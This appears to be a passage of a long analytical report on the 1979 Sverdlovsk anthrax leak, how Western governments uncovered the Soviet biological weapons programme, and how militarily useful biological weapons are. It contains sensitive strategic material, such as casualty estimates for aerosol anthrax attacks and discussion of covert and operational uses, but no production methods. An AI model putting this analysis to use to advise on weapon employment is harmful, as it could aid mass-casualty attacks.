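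However, 39 of the 42 had bleeding lesions in the stomach or intestines, which seems to support the official story. The pathologists argued that the blood had carried bacteria there from the lungs. They acknowledged that they could compare their cases only with the expected effects of intestinal anthrax, because nobody had published a comparable study of people who had died of it. But intestinal infection would not easily explain why every victim had the same damage in the chest. The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, but not where the spores had come from.

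### The map

To find the source, Meselson's team needed to know where each victim had been in early April. They started with a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. A group led by the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and survivors or their relatives in nine other cases. The researchers also read gravestones, autopsy notes and surviving hospital lists. Their final list had 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

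The investigators had both home and workplace addresses for 66 of the 77 patients. They mapped where each of the 66 had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six patients had jobs that might have taken them into the strip, such as driving a truck.

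Five army reservists helped to fix the date of the release. They lived and worked elsewhere, but that week they attended classes at Compound 32, an army base just south of Compound 19, and went home each evening. One family's diary confirmed that the classes began on 2 April, so the reservists could hardly have been infected at the base before then. The first victims were ill by 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. It blew from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the reports for the rest of the month.

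The livestock deaths also fit a wind-borne release better than contaminated meat. Animals died of anthrax in six villages up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19, all along a southward extension of the strip. In Abramovo, the most distant village, residents lost seven sheep and a cow, starting on 5 April, but told the researchers that no person there had caught the disease. Contaminated meat should have made people ill wherever shops and traders sold it. A butcher who supplied one district might explain a cluster of human cases, but not why the cluster lay downwind of the compound and in line with the villages where animals died.

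The Soviet doctors had said that the livestock outbreak began in late March, which would mean that a leak in April could not have infected all the animals. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the first livestock losses with a recorded diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April. Anthrax had also existed in the region since before 1917, so an isolated earlier case would be weak evidence against a leak.

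Russian doubters also objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have infected far more people close to the site. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud reaches more people as it widens, which partly offsets its thinning. They also lacked exact locations for people inside the two compounds and had not conducted interviews in Compound 19. They could not explain why no patient was younger than 24, although few young people had fallen ill in outbreaks of inhalation anthrax in Russian villages early in the 20th century either. Neither gap does much to support the claim that contaminated meat caused the outbreak, and the strip, the date, the wind and the villages together are very hard to explain except by a leak from Compound 19.

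### The genetic studies

In *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims*, Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues (1998) recovered the bacterium's DNA from the preserved tissue of 11 victims. All 11 had the genes that make anthrax dangerous. The researchers also reported signs of at least four of the five known categories of strain. Each strain belongs to only one category, so the finding suggested that the victims had inhaled a mixture of strains, which would be hard to explain by a few infected animals.

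That finding has become less certain. In *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008) concluded that one strain had been dominant, after finding a rare genetic variant in one victim's tissue and then in every other sample that gave a usable result. With better technology, Sahl and colleagues reconstructed most of the bacterium's genome from two victims and found no trace of mixed strains in either, though they could not exclude them in other victims.

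The 2016 study also found no genetic engineering and no mutations that would make the bacterium resistant to drugs, and the strain closely resembled natural ones. This fits Leitenberg's statement that Soviet stockpiles consisted of unmodified strains, at least for 1979, when the new genetic work had barely begun. But a natural strain could also have come from a sick cow, so while the genetic studies add to what is known about the weapon, the case for a leak still depends on the autopsies and the map.

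### How many died, and how much escaped?

Published estimates of the death toll, including the Soviet and American figures, differ by more than a factor of ten. Witnesses cited in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* put it at about 105, and the same survey mentions an article that put it as high as 1,000. *The sepsis model*, a medical review of inhalation anthrax, cites an analysis that estimated about 250 cases and 100 deaths.

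| Source of the estimate | Cases | Deaths | Spores released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet doctors, 1988 | 96 | 64 | none (they denied a leak) |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | 1,000 or more | hundreds | up to 10 kilograms |
| Meselson and colleagues, 1994 | 77 documented | 66 | a few milligrams to nearly a gram |
| Analysis cited in *The sepsis model* | about 250 | 100 | no figure |
| Witnesses, in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* | no figure | about 105 | no figure |

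The best-supported death toll is at least 66. The researchers checked the government's list of deaths against other records and found few names missing. The list included 46 of the 48 people whom hospital lists recorded as dead. The part of the cemetery reserved for anthrax victims had 61 gravestones with names from the list and five that the researchers could not read. Hundreds more victims would have had to be buried somewhere else. Some deaths inside Compound 19 could have gone unrecorded, so a total of about 100 is possible. The 66 deaths and the 11 survivors the team traced add up to 77 cases, but the true number was probably well above that, because Soviet doctors had reported 32 survivors.

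The amount released is much less certain. Meselson and colleagues estimated it from the share of people at one factory who died, which required assuming how easily anthrax infects humans. Two reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of 150. Even their upper estimate is about 10,000 times smaller than the American figure of 10 kilograms. The Defense Intelligence Agency explained that it had relied partly on how much different kinds of accident could release, so its figure probably depended heavily on its assumption that there had been an explosion.

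### Why good scientists believed the story

Much of the official Soviet account was true. Animals had died, officials had burned meat, and the Soviet doctors' death toll was nearly right. The American government was right about the cause but exaggerated the number of deaths. A scientist comparing the two accounts in 1988 could well have found the Soviet one more careful.

The Soviet side also had nearly all the evidence. The KGB had the records, and foreigners could question only the doctors whom Moscow allowed them to meet. These doctors had been in Sverdlovsk, and some may have believed what they said. A physician who saw the damage to the victims' intestines, but not the pattern across all 42 autopsies, could have made an honest mistake. Yampolskaya, who attended the Moscow meetings, later co-wrote both studies that refuted the official account.

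Meselson's view of biological weapons may also have influenced his judgement. He told Congress in 1990 that the United States had given them up because they offered nothing that its nuclear weapons did not, while its programme risked teaching others how to make them. If he found that argument compelling, he might easily have assumed that Soviet leaders would too. Soviet officials seem to have made the opposite mistake about the Americans. To his credit, Meselson kept asking to see the evidence, and he published what he found when it contradicted the account he had thought plausible.

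A small team could have settled the question in 1980 if it had been given the victims' names and addresses and access to the tissue samples. The other evidence was available to foreign scientists, since the weather records were in an archive in Colorado and Soviet journals reported the livestock deaths that year. Meselson's team did the work in two visits, in 1992 and 1993, by which time families remembered less. But the BWC gave nobody the right to send a team in 1980, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council.

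Proof of a leak would not have established a breach of the treaty, because Article I permits protective work and the staff of Compound 19 claimed to have been working on a vaccine. A release of less than a gram could have come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons plant, since the amount that escapes is a poor guide to how much was in the building. The 1994 study identified where the spores came from but did not establish what the staff had been doing there. Outsiders needed testimony from people who had worked in the programme to learn that.

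## How did the whole Soviet programme come to light?

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and gave testimony about the programme. By then, American intelligence agencies had suspected for at least twenty years that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. They were right that it was breaking the treaty, but they had underestimated the scale of the work and concentrated on military sites, although nearly half the programme's staff worked for Biopreparat.

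### What American intelligence believed before 1989

In 1954 American analysts knew of no specific Soviet biological weapons programme, although the Soviet army had started one in 1928. By 1963 they thought Soviet research could support a complete weapons programme, but had identified no factory for mass production and had no evidence of a stockpile. Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996) cites both estimates.

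The estimate of 13 February 1969, reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), went further. The analysts wrote that almost all the earlier evidence could have come from public health or defensive work, but that recent evidence pointed to weapons. They could not say which agents the Soviets had, or in what quantities. The CIA prepared the estimate with the State and Defense Departments and the National Security Agency. The FBI, which was then feeding Soviet spies false reports about American weapons, abstained because its representative considered the subject outside his jurisdiction.

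They also judged that the Soviets probably doubted the value of biological weapons in many battlefield situations, because the effects were delayed and unpredictable. They thought the Soviet Union was highly unlikely to use the weapons in a first strategic attack, but some evidence suggested that senior commanders might receive them if Warsaw Pact forces had to retreat.

The estimate described Soviet opinion in 1969 fairly well, as the military command was losing interest at the time. But the Central Committee approved the expansion less than three years later, and nothing in the estimate suggested that a few ambitious biologists might change the generals' minds.

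American officials knew they had little intelligence on the Soviet programme. On 30 October 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked a White House meeting how the government got it. Censors have blacked out the answer in the minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Kissinger said a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort, but it was unclear whether this meant chemical or biological weapons. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that after a strict nuclear agreement the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability that it could not match. Nixon renounced American biological weapons less than four weeks later.

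American and British agencies suspected Soviet weapons work before the BWC took effect, and their suspicions grew during the 1970s, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. They singled out several sites, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk and a site at Zagorsk, near Moscow. But they could learn little from satellite images because, as Smithson points out, biological weapons facilities have few distinctive external features, and even inside them peaceful and military work look much alike. The agencies also seem to have missed a 1971 smallpox outbreak at Aralsk, in Kazakhstan. It reportedly followed a Soviet weapons test, and the health authorities kept it secret.

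After the Sverdlovsk leak, the American government began to accuse the Soviet Union openly, and from 1984 its annual reports to Congress listed the country as violating the BWC. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in its public 1986 booklet that it had seen no reduction in offensive work since the treaty took effect, and that the effort was far too large for any peaceful or protective purpose. It also said the Soviet military was using the new biotechnology, a Soviet priority since 1974, to improve its weapons. Later evidence supported all of these claims.

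The agency was less accurate about who did the work. It wrote that the Ministry of Defence had established and controlled the weapons plants, and that the army's Chemical Troops oversaw weapons development. In fact the 15th Directorate ran the programme, and much of it was hidden in Biopreparat. The agency did find part of the connection when it noticed that the ministry was paying for work at several microbiological institutes.

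Outsiders had some reason to be sceptical. The agency acknowledged in its foreword that peaceful and military disease research were "virtually indistinguishable". It also repeated an accusation, disputed by many scientists, that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins for use in Southeast Asia. That same year the Soviet ambassador told a BWC review conference that his country neither had nor was developing biological weapons. Yet in November 1986, Soviet leaders were discussing whether to destroy their stockpiles.

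The Soviet Union made its first declaration under the new information exchange in October 1987. It listed five military laboratories, including those at Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, which Western agencies already suspected.

### Pasechnik's evidence

Pasechnik contacted the British embassy in Paris during his first trip abroad, which he had made to buy laboratory equipment. Smithson describes him as the first high-level defector from the programme. Only a handful of the most trusted weapons scientists could travel abroad. Those who objected to the work had nobody to tell inside the country, because censors checked everything before publication and the parliament approved whatever the party proposed.

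He told British and American officials about a system of laboratories that officially belonged to civilian agencies but worked on weapons. Leitenberg partly credits the Soviet Union's own 1989 declaration with exposing the system. The two sources complemented each other. A government can declare an institute and still describe its research as peaceful, so it took an insider to explain what the research was for.

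According to NTI, the two governments now realised that they had underestimated the violation. But Pasechnik's knowledge was limited because he had worked in Biopreparat, not in the military laboratories that held the stockpiles.

### The private protest and Gorbachev's denials

In the spring of 1990 (mid-March, by Leitenberg's account), the American and British governments jointly and privately asked the Soviet government to end the programme. They raised it as many as fifteen more times between May 1990 and July 1991. President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers and their ambassadors in Moscow all took part.

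Mikhail Gorbachev told Bush, Thatcher and the American secretary of state, James Baker, that no such programme existed. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew it did. He may not have known its full extent, because Soviet military officials habitually lied to him and to the Politburo.

It is hard to say whether Gorbachev could have closed the programme. He had pushed through large cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons against the wishes of his own Ministry of Defence. But by 1990 the Warsaw Pact was breaking up, Moscow was short of food, the Baltic republics and Georgia were demanding independence, and he had turned to hard-liners for support. He may have thought he could avoid a fight with the generals over a programme he officially denied having. The Soviet Union apparently started destroying its stockpiles in late 1989, three years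 after its leaders first discussed doing so. The timing suggests that Pasechnik's defection prompted this, but that is a guess.

The pressure also led to visits. Western officials entered a Soviet facility for the first time in 1991, and Soviet officials toured American ones. The Soviet hosts denied every violation, and after seeing the American sites, the Soviet side accused the United States of continuing offensive work. The visits did little to settle the matter because each government could interpret what it saw to fit what it already believed, as the Soviet health minister had done after his American tour in 1972.

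### Why Washington and London kept quiet

In its 1990 compliance report and again at the treaty's 1991 review conference, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC. But the United States and Britain kept secret the new evidence and the pressure they were putting on Gorbachev. Britain did not let Pasechnik speak publicly until 1993.

The British and American governments' reasons for not going public are largely inferred. The most likely reason is that they did not want to weaken Gorbachev, with whom they were negotiating over German reunification and large reductions in missiles, tanks and other arms. A public charge that he was lying about a banned weapon could have wrecked those talks and helped the hard-liners, who attempted a coup against him in August 1991. If they raised the matter privately, he could still close the programme without admitting that it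 had existed. The two governments probably also wanted to protect Pasechnik and to keep Moscow guessing about how much he had told them.

This discretion let Gorbachev deny the programme without having to answer to the treaty's other members, and it left them to judge Soviet compliance without the best evidence.

The BWC's complaint procedure was of little use to the British and American governments because the Soviet Union could veto a complaint in the Security Council. A complaint would also have revealed their evidence, which depended heavily on one defector, to Moscow, probably with no inspection in return, and would have made it harder to continue the private talks. Consultations under Article V were closer to what they were already doing. A vetoed complaint might still have embarrassed the Soviet government and given other members a reason to ask questions. It would have been worth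 trying if the two governments had cared mainly about the treaty's authority, but they seem to have cared more about Gorbachev and the other agreements.

### Alibek and the Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin made the first admission in January 1992, just before a visit to the United States, when he spoke of "a lag in implementing" the convention. In April he issued a decree banning any work that violated it. He also had a financial reason to cooperate. The US Senate had passed legislation that withheld money for dismantling Russia's strategic weapons unless the US president could certify that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements.

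Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected to the United States that year. He had helped to manage the whole organisation, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute. Much of what is now known about the programme comes from Alibek's long debriefing. He also told the Americans that Russia was keeping parts of it going. By September the American and British governments had concluded that the work was continuing despite Yeltsin's decree.

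They then obtained the Trilateral Statement, which the three countries agreed in Moscow that month. Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its testing site. It said it had cut the staff of its military biological programmes by half and their funding by 30 per cent. These partial cuts were already a retreat from Yeltsin's promise in February to stop the research and spend nothing on it. The three countries also agreed to visit one another's non-military sites at any time and with unrestricted access, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories on terms still to be negotiated.

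General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had put in charge of disarmament, told a Russian newspaper that month that remnants of the offensive programme had survived until 1991 and that Russia had since stopped it completely. He added that there were no stockpiles to destroy, because biological weapons do not keep for long. The Politburo's 1986 discussions contradict this.

Visits to civilian sites went ahead in 1993 and 1994. The *Washington Post*, which Leitenberg cites, reported that the visits revealed a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" and with links to the military. Another defector arrived in the autumn of 1993, and by April 1994 American officials said they had evidence that an offensive programme was still running. At a summit in May 1995, Russia agreed in principle to let visitors into the military laboratories that August. No visit had taken place by May 1996,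 and the process ended that year.

NTI attributes the failure to competing diplomatic business, disputes over the visits, doubts about Russia's openness and the deadlock over military sites. Leitenberg writes that Russian negotiators "ran these negotiations into the ground" and that Yeltsin had long since lost interest. Both accounts point to the same underlying problem, which is that Yeltsin had left disarmament to people with strong reasons to obstruct it. Many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme now controlled Russia's biological defence and the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament.

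The civilian side turned out much better. American and European aid helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to peaceful work, and the donors could visit and see the work being done there. Institutes that had lost their state funding probably needed the money enough to accept visitors. The Ministry of Defence did not need it that badly, and its three main biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

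### What each side says now

The U.S. State Department (2025) assesses in its April compliance report that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the BWC. According to the report, Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. The United States and Russia held no talks on the subject in 2024.

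This is a much firmer judgement than American officials made in the 1990s. In April 1996 the Defense Department wrote only that Russia might be retaining the capability to produce agents. The State Department's public evidence is less conclusive than its finding. The department describes costly renovations at the former Zagorsk centre, now called Sergiyev Posad, where the Soviet Union once worked on viral weapons. It adds that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in its annual declarations and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

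If the finding were true, one would expect renovation and secrecy, but a secretive government's defensive laboratory might look similar. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that outsiders could not know whether the closed laboratories were still doing offensive work. He was also troubled that Vladimir Putin had listed "genetic" weapons among future military technologies in 2012 and never explained the remark. American officials may have better evidence that they keep secret. Their predecessors in 1986 reached the right conclusion but published little evidence for it.

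Russia says that it has no biological weapons stockpile and does no illegal work. Its Defence Ministry also said in June 2026 that newly declassified American documents supported its claim that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military biological work, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied the microbes behind plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases. Studying these microbes for peaceful purposes is lawful, so the map does not establish a violation.

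Ukraine denies the claim. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* ("Russia has received no answers from the US and Ukraine on biolabs") reports that Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that neither the US nor Ukraine had answered Russia's questions. The article adds that in November 2022 the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution to set up an investigating commission.

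Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington has accused Moscow of withholding details about the unexplained death of a worker from a plague research centre. The complaint concerns Russia's international health obligations, not the BWC, and the death alone is not evidence of weapons work.

### Three delays

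The time it took to uncover the programme depends on what counts as uncovering it. Counting from March 1975, when the treaty took effect, the delays were roughly these:

| Stage | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion, in secret | American and British agencies already suspected the Soviet Union | none |
| Suspicion, in public | News of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, early 1980 | 5 years |
| Formal American finding | Report to Congress, January 1984 | almost 9 years |
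| Proof, for two governments | Pasechnik's defection, October 1989 | 14½ years |
| Proof, for everyone | Yeltsin's admission and decree, January to April 1992 | 17 years |
| End, according to Russia | Work stopped in 1992 | 17 years |
| End, according to the United States | Not yet, as of April 2025 | 50 years so far |

Better satellites would probably not have brought proof much sooner, because the missing information was the purpose of the work. An earlier defector could have revealed it, and inspectors with the right to question staff and read records might have found it too. The timing was partly luck. Pasechnik got the chance to defect when his superiors let him go to France. If they had refused, Western governments might have learned the truth only after the Soviet collapse.

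For more than two years between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's decree, the American and British governments knew about the violation but could not stop it. Most of the change came after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia needed foreign money. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence whether or when the military part of the programme ended.

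## How useful are biological weapons in war?

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons if they would not have helped it in a war, however many the Soviet Union made. What a state loses by complying with a ban therefore depends largely on the weapon's military utility, meaning how much it helps the state achieve its aims in war, given its other weapons. Biological weapons could be used against troops, against cities, in covert sabotage or in terrorism. They are poor weapons against a prepared army, and a state with nuclear weapons has little need of them against cities. They could still kill a very large number of civilians.

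### Against troops

Most infectious agents take several days to make anyone ill, and an infected soldier can keep fighting until then. This makes these agents almost useless for stopping an attack already under way. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress, lists other drawbacks. The effects depend on the weather and the time of day, and can be unpredictable or uncontrollable. Most agents decay quickly, while those that persist may contaminate ground the attacker wants to cross. Biological weapons also leave buildings and equipment intact, so the enemy can use them again.

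Troops are much easier to protect than civilians. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) points out that filtered air protects against every airborne agent, and that modern armies already have gas masks and sealed vehicles because of the threat from chemical weapons. It was hard to know when to use them, because no detector at the time gave fast and reliable warning. But once one side had used biological weapons in a war, the other would probably order its troops to protect themselves whenever they came under attack, so an attacker could not count on surprise for long.

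Biological weapons can harm the attacker's own troops, as Japan's use of them in China shows. The Japanese army attacked at least 11 Chinese cities with biological weapons before and during the Second World War. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the attacks had little military effect and killed an estimated 700 civilians, though some historians consider that figure far too low. Contamination of Chinese territory also caused thousands of casualties among Japanese troops.

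A contagious disease would add to this danger because it could spread to the attacker's own population, its allies and neutral countries. But most agents that states have considered for war do not pass easily from person to person. Meselson and colleagues call it a misconception that the older agents would have spread far beyond the people attacked. The objection that biological weapons are uncontrollable therefore applies only to some of them, though these include contagious diseases that the Soviet Union worked on, such as plague.

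Even a state that spends heavily on biological weapons cannot be sure how they will perform. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, contrasts them with nuclear weapons, whose effects governments have measured in detail. Nobody can test a biological weapon realistically without infecting people on a huge scale. Iraq's use of chemical weapons suggests how much practice matters. The Iraqi army apparently learned to coordinate chemical attacks with its other operations only in 1986, after years of war with Iran, and no modern army has had comparable practice with biological weapons.

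Biological weapons might still have some use in a slow war. Zilinskas, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, thought they could help against fixed positions in a long war of attrition, and Iraq experimented with biological warheads for short-range rockets late in its war with Iran. Koblentz argues that careful planning could overcome most of the drawbacks. That argument is more convincing for an aggressor who can choose the time and place than for an army responding to an attack.

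### Why a nuclear power gains little

In the early 1960s Matthew Meselson visited Fort Detrick, the centre of the American biological weapons programme, and asked his guide why the country was making anthrax weapons. The guide replied that they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Cross and Klotz write in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* that Meselson immediately saw this as a reason to stop. He reasoned that the United States could afford expensive weapons that most other countries could not, so it should not pioneer a cheap way to kill people on a large scale.

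He developed the argument in Scientific American's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1970), published about six months after President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He wrote that they would add "little, if anything" to the American deterrent, but that their spread to other countries would be a major threat. If the United States established the technology and weakened the customs that restrained other states, many more countries might acquire it. The weapons would not save money either, because the United States would have to buy them in addition to its existing forces.

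Meselson wrote that nobody had ever produced a convincing scenario for using biological weapons, although the United States had a large factory for making them. In the best attempt he knew of, a large friendly force was trapped by enemy troops spread out among civilians, and the alternatives were nuclear weapons or surrender. An agent that made people ill but rarely killed them might delay the enemy long enough for a rescue. He objected that the agent would still kill many civilians, particularly infants and the infirm, and that the death rate in war might be much higher than in natural outbreaks. Using it might also widen the war and encourage other countries to acquire lethal agents, since the same facilities can make both kinds.

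This is a strong argument for a country in America's position, but Meselson overestimated how many people would accept it. He wrote in the same article that there seemed to be no serious interest in biological weapons "in high military circles anywhere". The following year, the Soviet leadership approved an expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so by his reasoning it too should have gained little from biological ones. Either its generals saw a use that he had missed, or they accepted the programme for other reasons.

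Koblentz agrees that the weapons may have had only marginal utility for the United States in 1969, but thinks it is a mistake to generalise from that case. He rejects the economist Thomas Schelling's description of them as "ridiculous weapons that nobody is interested in having". He also notes that while American officials were telling the public that the weapons lacked military utility, the same officials had privately concluded that the weapons were destructive and accessible enough to pose a serious threat if they spread. A government that wants other countries to give up a weapon has good reason to call it useless, so its public statements are weak evidence of what it believes.

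### Field trials and casualty estimates

The US Army's field trials are the best evidence that biological weapons can work on a large scale. From 1962, the American military carried out trials on land and at sea under a programme called Project 112. Koblentz writes that the Army's tests in the 1950s and 1960s showed how easy it would be to attack buildings, subway systems, air bases and cities covertly. His source is William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme who knew the trials well but had some interest in the programme's reputation. The trials could not show how many people would have fallen ill in a real attack, or whether it would have changed the course of a war. But they make it hard to argue that nobody used the weapons because they would not have worked.

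Casualty estimates had to fill that gap. According to Koblentz, the World Health Organization estimated in 1970 that an anthrax attack on a medium-sized city could cause 200,000 casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated deaths from several kinds of attack in 1993:

| Attack on unprotected people in a city | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Nerve gas from one aircraft | 300 to 8,000 |
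| Anthrax from one aircraft, in the weather least helpful to the attacker | 130,000 to 460,000 |
| The same, in intermediate weather | 420,000 to 1.4 million |
| The same, in the weather most helpful to the attacker | 1 million to 3 million |
| Atomic bomb of the size used on Hiroshima | 23,000 to 80,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 570,000 to 1.9 million |

The agency called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". It assumed the attacker would spread the agent very efficiently and nobody in the area would have any protection. Scientists are also unsure how easily anthrax infects people, as attempts to estimate the Sverdlovsk release showed. The agency's figures therefore give only a rough idea of the scale.

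The estimates still help explain why soldiers and public health officials see the weapons differently. A change in the weather alters the anthrax estimate about sevenfold. A general could hardly plan an advance around such an unreliable weapon, but even the lowest estimate would mean catastrophe for the city's people. Civilians would have no masks or shelters, and Meselson and colleagues thought providing them, along with alarms and regular drills, would be immensely expensive and stressful.

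However, killing civilians does not necessarily win a war, and a nuclear power can already threaten to kill them. Nuclear weapons act immediately, have much more predictable effects, and destroy factories and bases, which biological weapons leave standing. Even if the worst estimates were correct, a biological arsenal would add little to a nuclear power's ability to destroy cities.

### Soviet plans for using them

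The case for using biological weapons in war is stronger for targets between the front line and the cities. Koblentz thinks they may be most useful against an army's supplies, reinforcements and command posts. A delay of several days before people fell ill would matter less there, because the attacker could plan for it, and an army that could not supply itself or coordinate its units might lose even if few of its soldiers died. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise concluded that a sudden epidemic could paralyse both fighting and supply units, at least temporarily.

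According to Koblentz, the Soviet Union, the United States and Iraq all developed doctrine for attacks of this kind, which soldiers call operational, and for strategic attacks on city populations and agriculture. John Steinbruner, an arms control scholar whom Koblentz quotes, suggested that Soviet planners might have hoped to weaken Western Europe's urban populations enough for an occupying army to do what would otherwise have been impossible. Steinbruner was speculating about their reasoning rather than quoting a Soviet plan.

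The evidence about Soviet plans for using biological weapons is thin. Koblentz's account of the operational doctrine relies on an interview with Ken Alibek, who is a less reliable source on the Defence Ministry's weapons than on Biopreparat. The Soviet military plausibly had some doctrine for using these weapons, since the state kept stockpiles and standby factories, but it is unclear what orders commanders would have received in a war.

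The Soviet doctrine is good evidence that some officers could imagine a use for biological weapons, but much weaker evidence that using them would have helped the Soviet Union in a war. Armies write plans for most of the weapons they own. The US Army had a field manual on using chemical and biological agents in 1966, three years before the country decided it did not need the biological ones.

Western commanders have nevertheless taken the operational threat seriously. The Office of Technology Assessment called a biological attack on coalition forces in Saudi Arabia "one nightmare scenario" of the 1991 Gulf War. The general in charge of the US Army's chemical and biological defence said afterwards that developing countries saw such weapons as "a potential equalizer". He had a budgetary interest in stressing the threat, but American forces overseas do depend on a small number of large ports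 and airfields, which often use civilian workers who have little protection.

### Covert sabotage

Since 1945, states are known to have found biological weapons practical only for covert use. Cross and Klotz cite research by Seth Carus, who found 15 countries with known biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 2015, four more that probably had one and four that possibly did. Most of the known programmes were small and lasted only a few years. Carus concluded that since the Second World War only Israel, Rhodesia and South Africa had likely used biological weapons, all in assassinations and small operations by intelligence services or special forces. Information on most programmes is sparse and sometimes comes from a single source, so the list could be incomplete.

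In 1970 Jean de Villiers, a senior South African government chemist, advised that the country's climate was badly suited to biological weapons. In 1977 he wrote that they were neither a threat nor an advantage to South Africa, except in "severely limited and clandestine situations". By then the government was facing violent unrest at home, and in 1981 it began a secret programme, Project Coast, which supplied agents to special forces for assassinations and developed agents for use against guerrillas in Namibia. The government wanted the weapons for these purposes rather than for conventional war, so de Villiers's judgement about conventional war need not have changed.

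The main attraction of covert use is that people may mistake the resulting illness for a natural disease. That advantage probably shrinks as the attack grows, because one unexplained death may attract little attention but a large outbreak would bring in doctors and investigators. The Soviet government could hide the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak because it controlled the evidence, but a state that attacked another country would not control the evidence there. It also could not openly use the attack to force concessions from its enemy if it could never admit responsibility.

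### Terrorists

Most of the military objections do not apply to terrorists. A group that wants to cause fear does not need to hold ground or coordinate with advancing troops, and it may not care exactly when people fall ill or how many do. The anthrax letters mailed to American media and Senate offices in 2001 killed five people and infected another seventeen. This is a small toll by military standards, but the letters helped make biological weapons one of the main security concerns of the following decade.

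Terrorists have mostly lacked either the motive or the skill to use biological weapons. Koblentz argues that groups with ordinary political aims would lose support if they killed civilians indiscriminately with disease, so the most likely users are extremist religious groups, especially those that expect an apocalypse. He wrote in 2004 that the very few groups that wanted to use biological weapons on a large scale had been unable to develop the capability. According to Cross and Klotz, the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist whose job in a US government biodefence laboratory gave him advantages that an ordinary terrorist would not have.

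The casualty estimates are therefore a poor guide to what a typical terrorist group could do, because they assume an efficient attack of a kind that only large state programmes have prepared for. But terrorists' lack of skill has been one of the public's main protections, so help from AI could matter more for them than for a state that already has experienced scientists.

Cross and Klotz argued in 2020 that COVID-19 would discourage the use of disease as a weapon, because the pandemic had proved uncontrollable and indiscriminate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that the weaknesses it exposed might instead increase the risk of bioterrorism. Both could be right, since a government or group with a community to protect would have good reason to fear a contagious disease, but somebody who wanted society to collapse would not, as Cross and Klotz acknowledge. The pandemic also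 offers little reassurance about agents that do not spread from person to person.

### Why states judge the weapons differently

Koblentz gives several reasons why a weak state that wants to change the existing order may value biological weapons more than a strong state that is satisfied with it. Satisfied states care about treaties and their reputation with allies, while a ban is less likely to deter a government planning a war of conquest. Biological weapons depend on surprise, which favours whoever starts the war. They also leave intact the cities and factories that an invader might want to capture. As further support, Koblentz cites the record of chemical weapons. By his count, whenever they were used in a twentieth-century war, the side that started the fighting used them first.

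Koblentz (2009), in *Living Weapons*, argues that weaker states hoping to challenge the status quo may turn to biological weapons because they cannot match the United States in conventional forces. Cross and Klotz are more sceptical, and write that the weapons have "no practical military utility" when two armies fight each other. But they come close to Koblentz's position when they make a possible exception for North Korea, which they think would likely use the weapons in a war with South Korea to offset its enemies' superior forces.

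Scholars also disagree about whether biological weapons could deter attacks on weak states, as nuclear weapons deter attacks on strong ones. The political scientist Susan Martin has argued that they could, but Koblentz answers that their effects are too uncertain and too open to countermeasures for a state to be confident of retaliating effectively. He therefore rejects the popular label "the poor man's atomic bomb", according to a review of his book in Lawfare. His argument is more convincing than Martin's for secret programmes like the Soviet one, which cannot deter anyone. A state that let its neighbours suspect it had such a programme might make them more cautious, but it would also invite sanctions or a pre-emptive attack.

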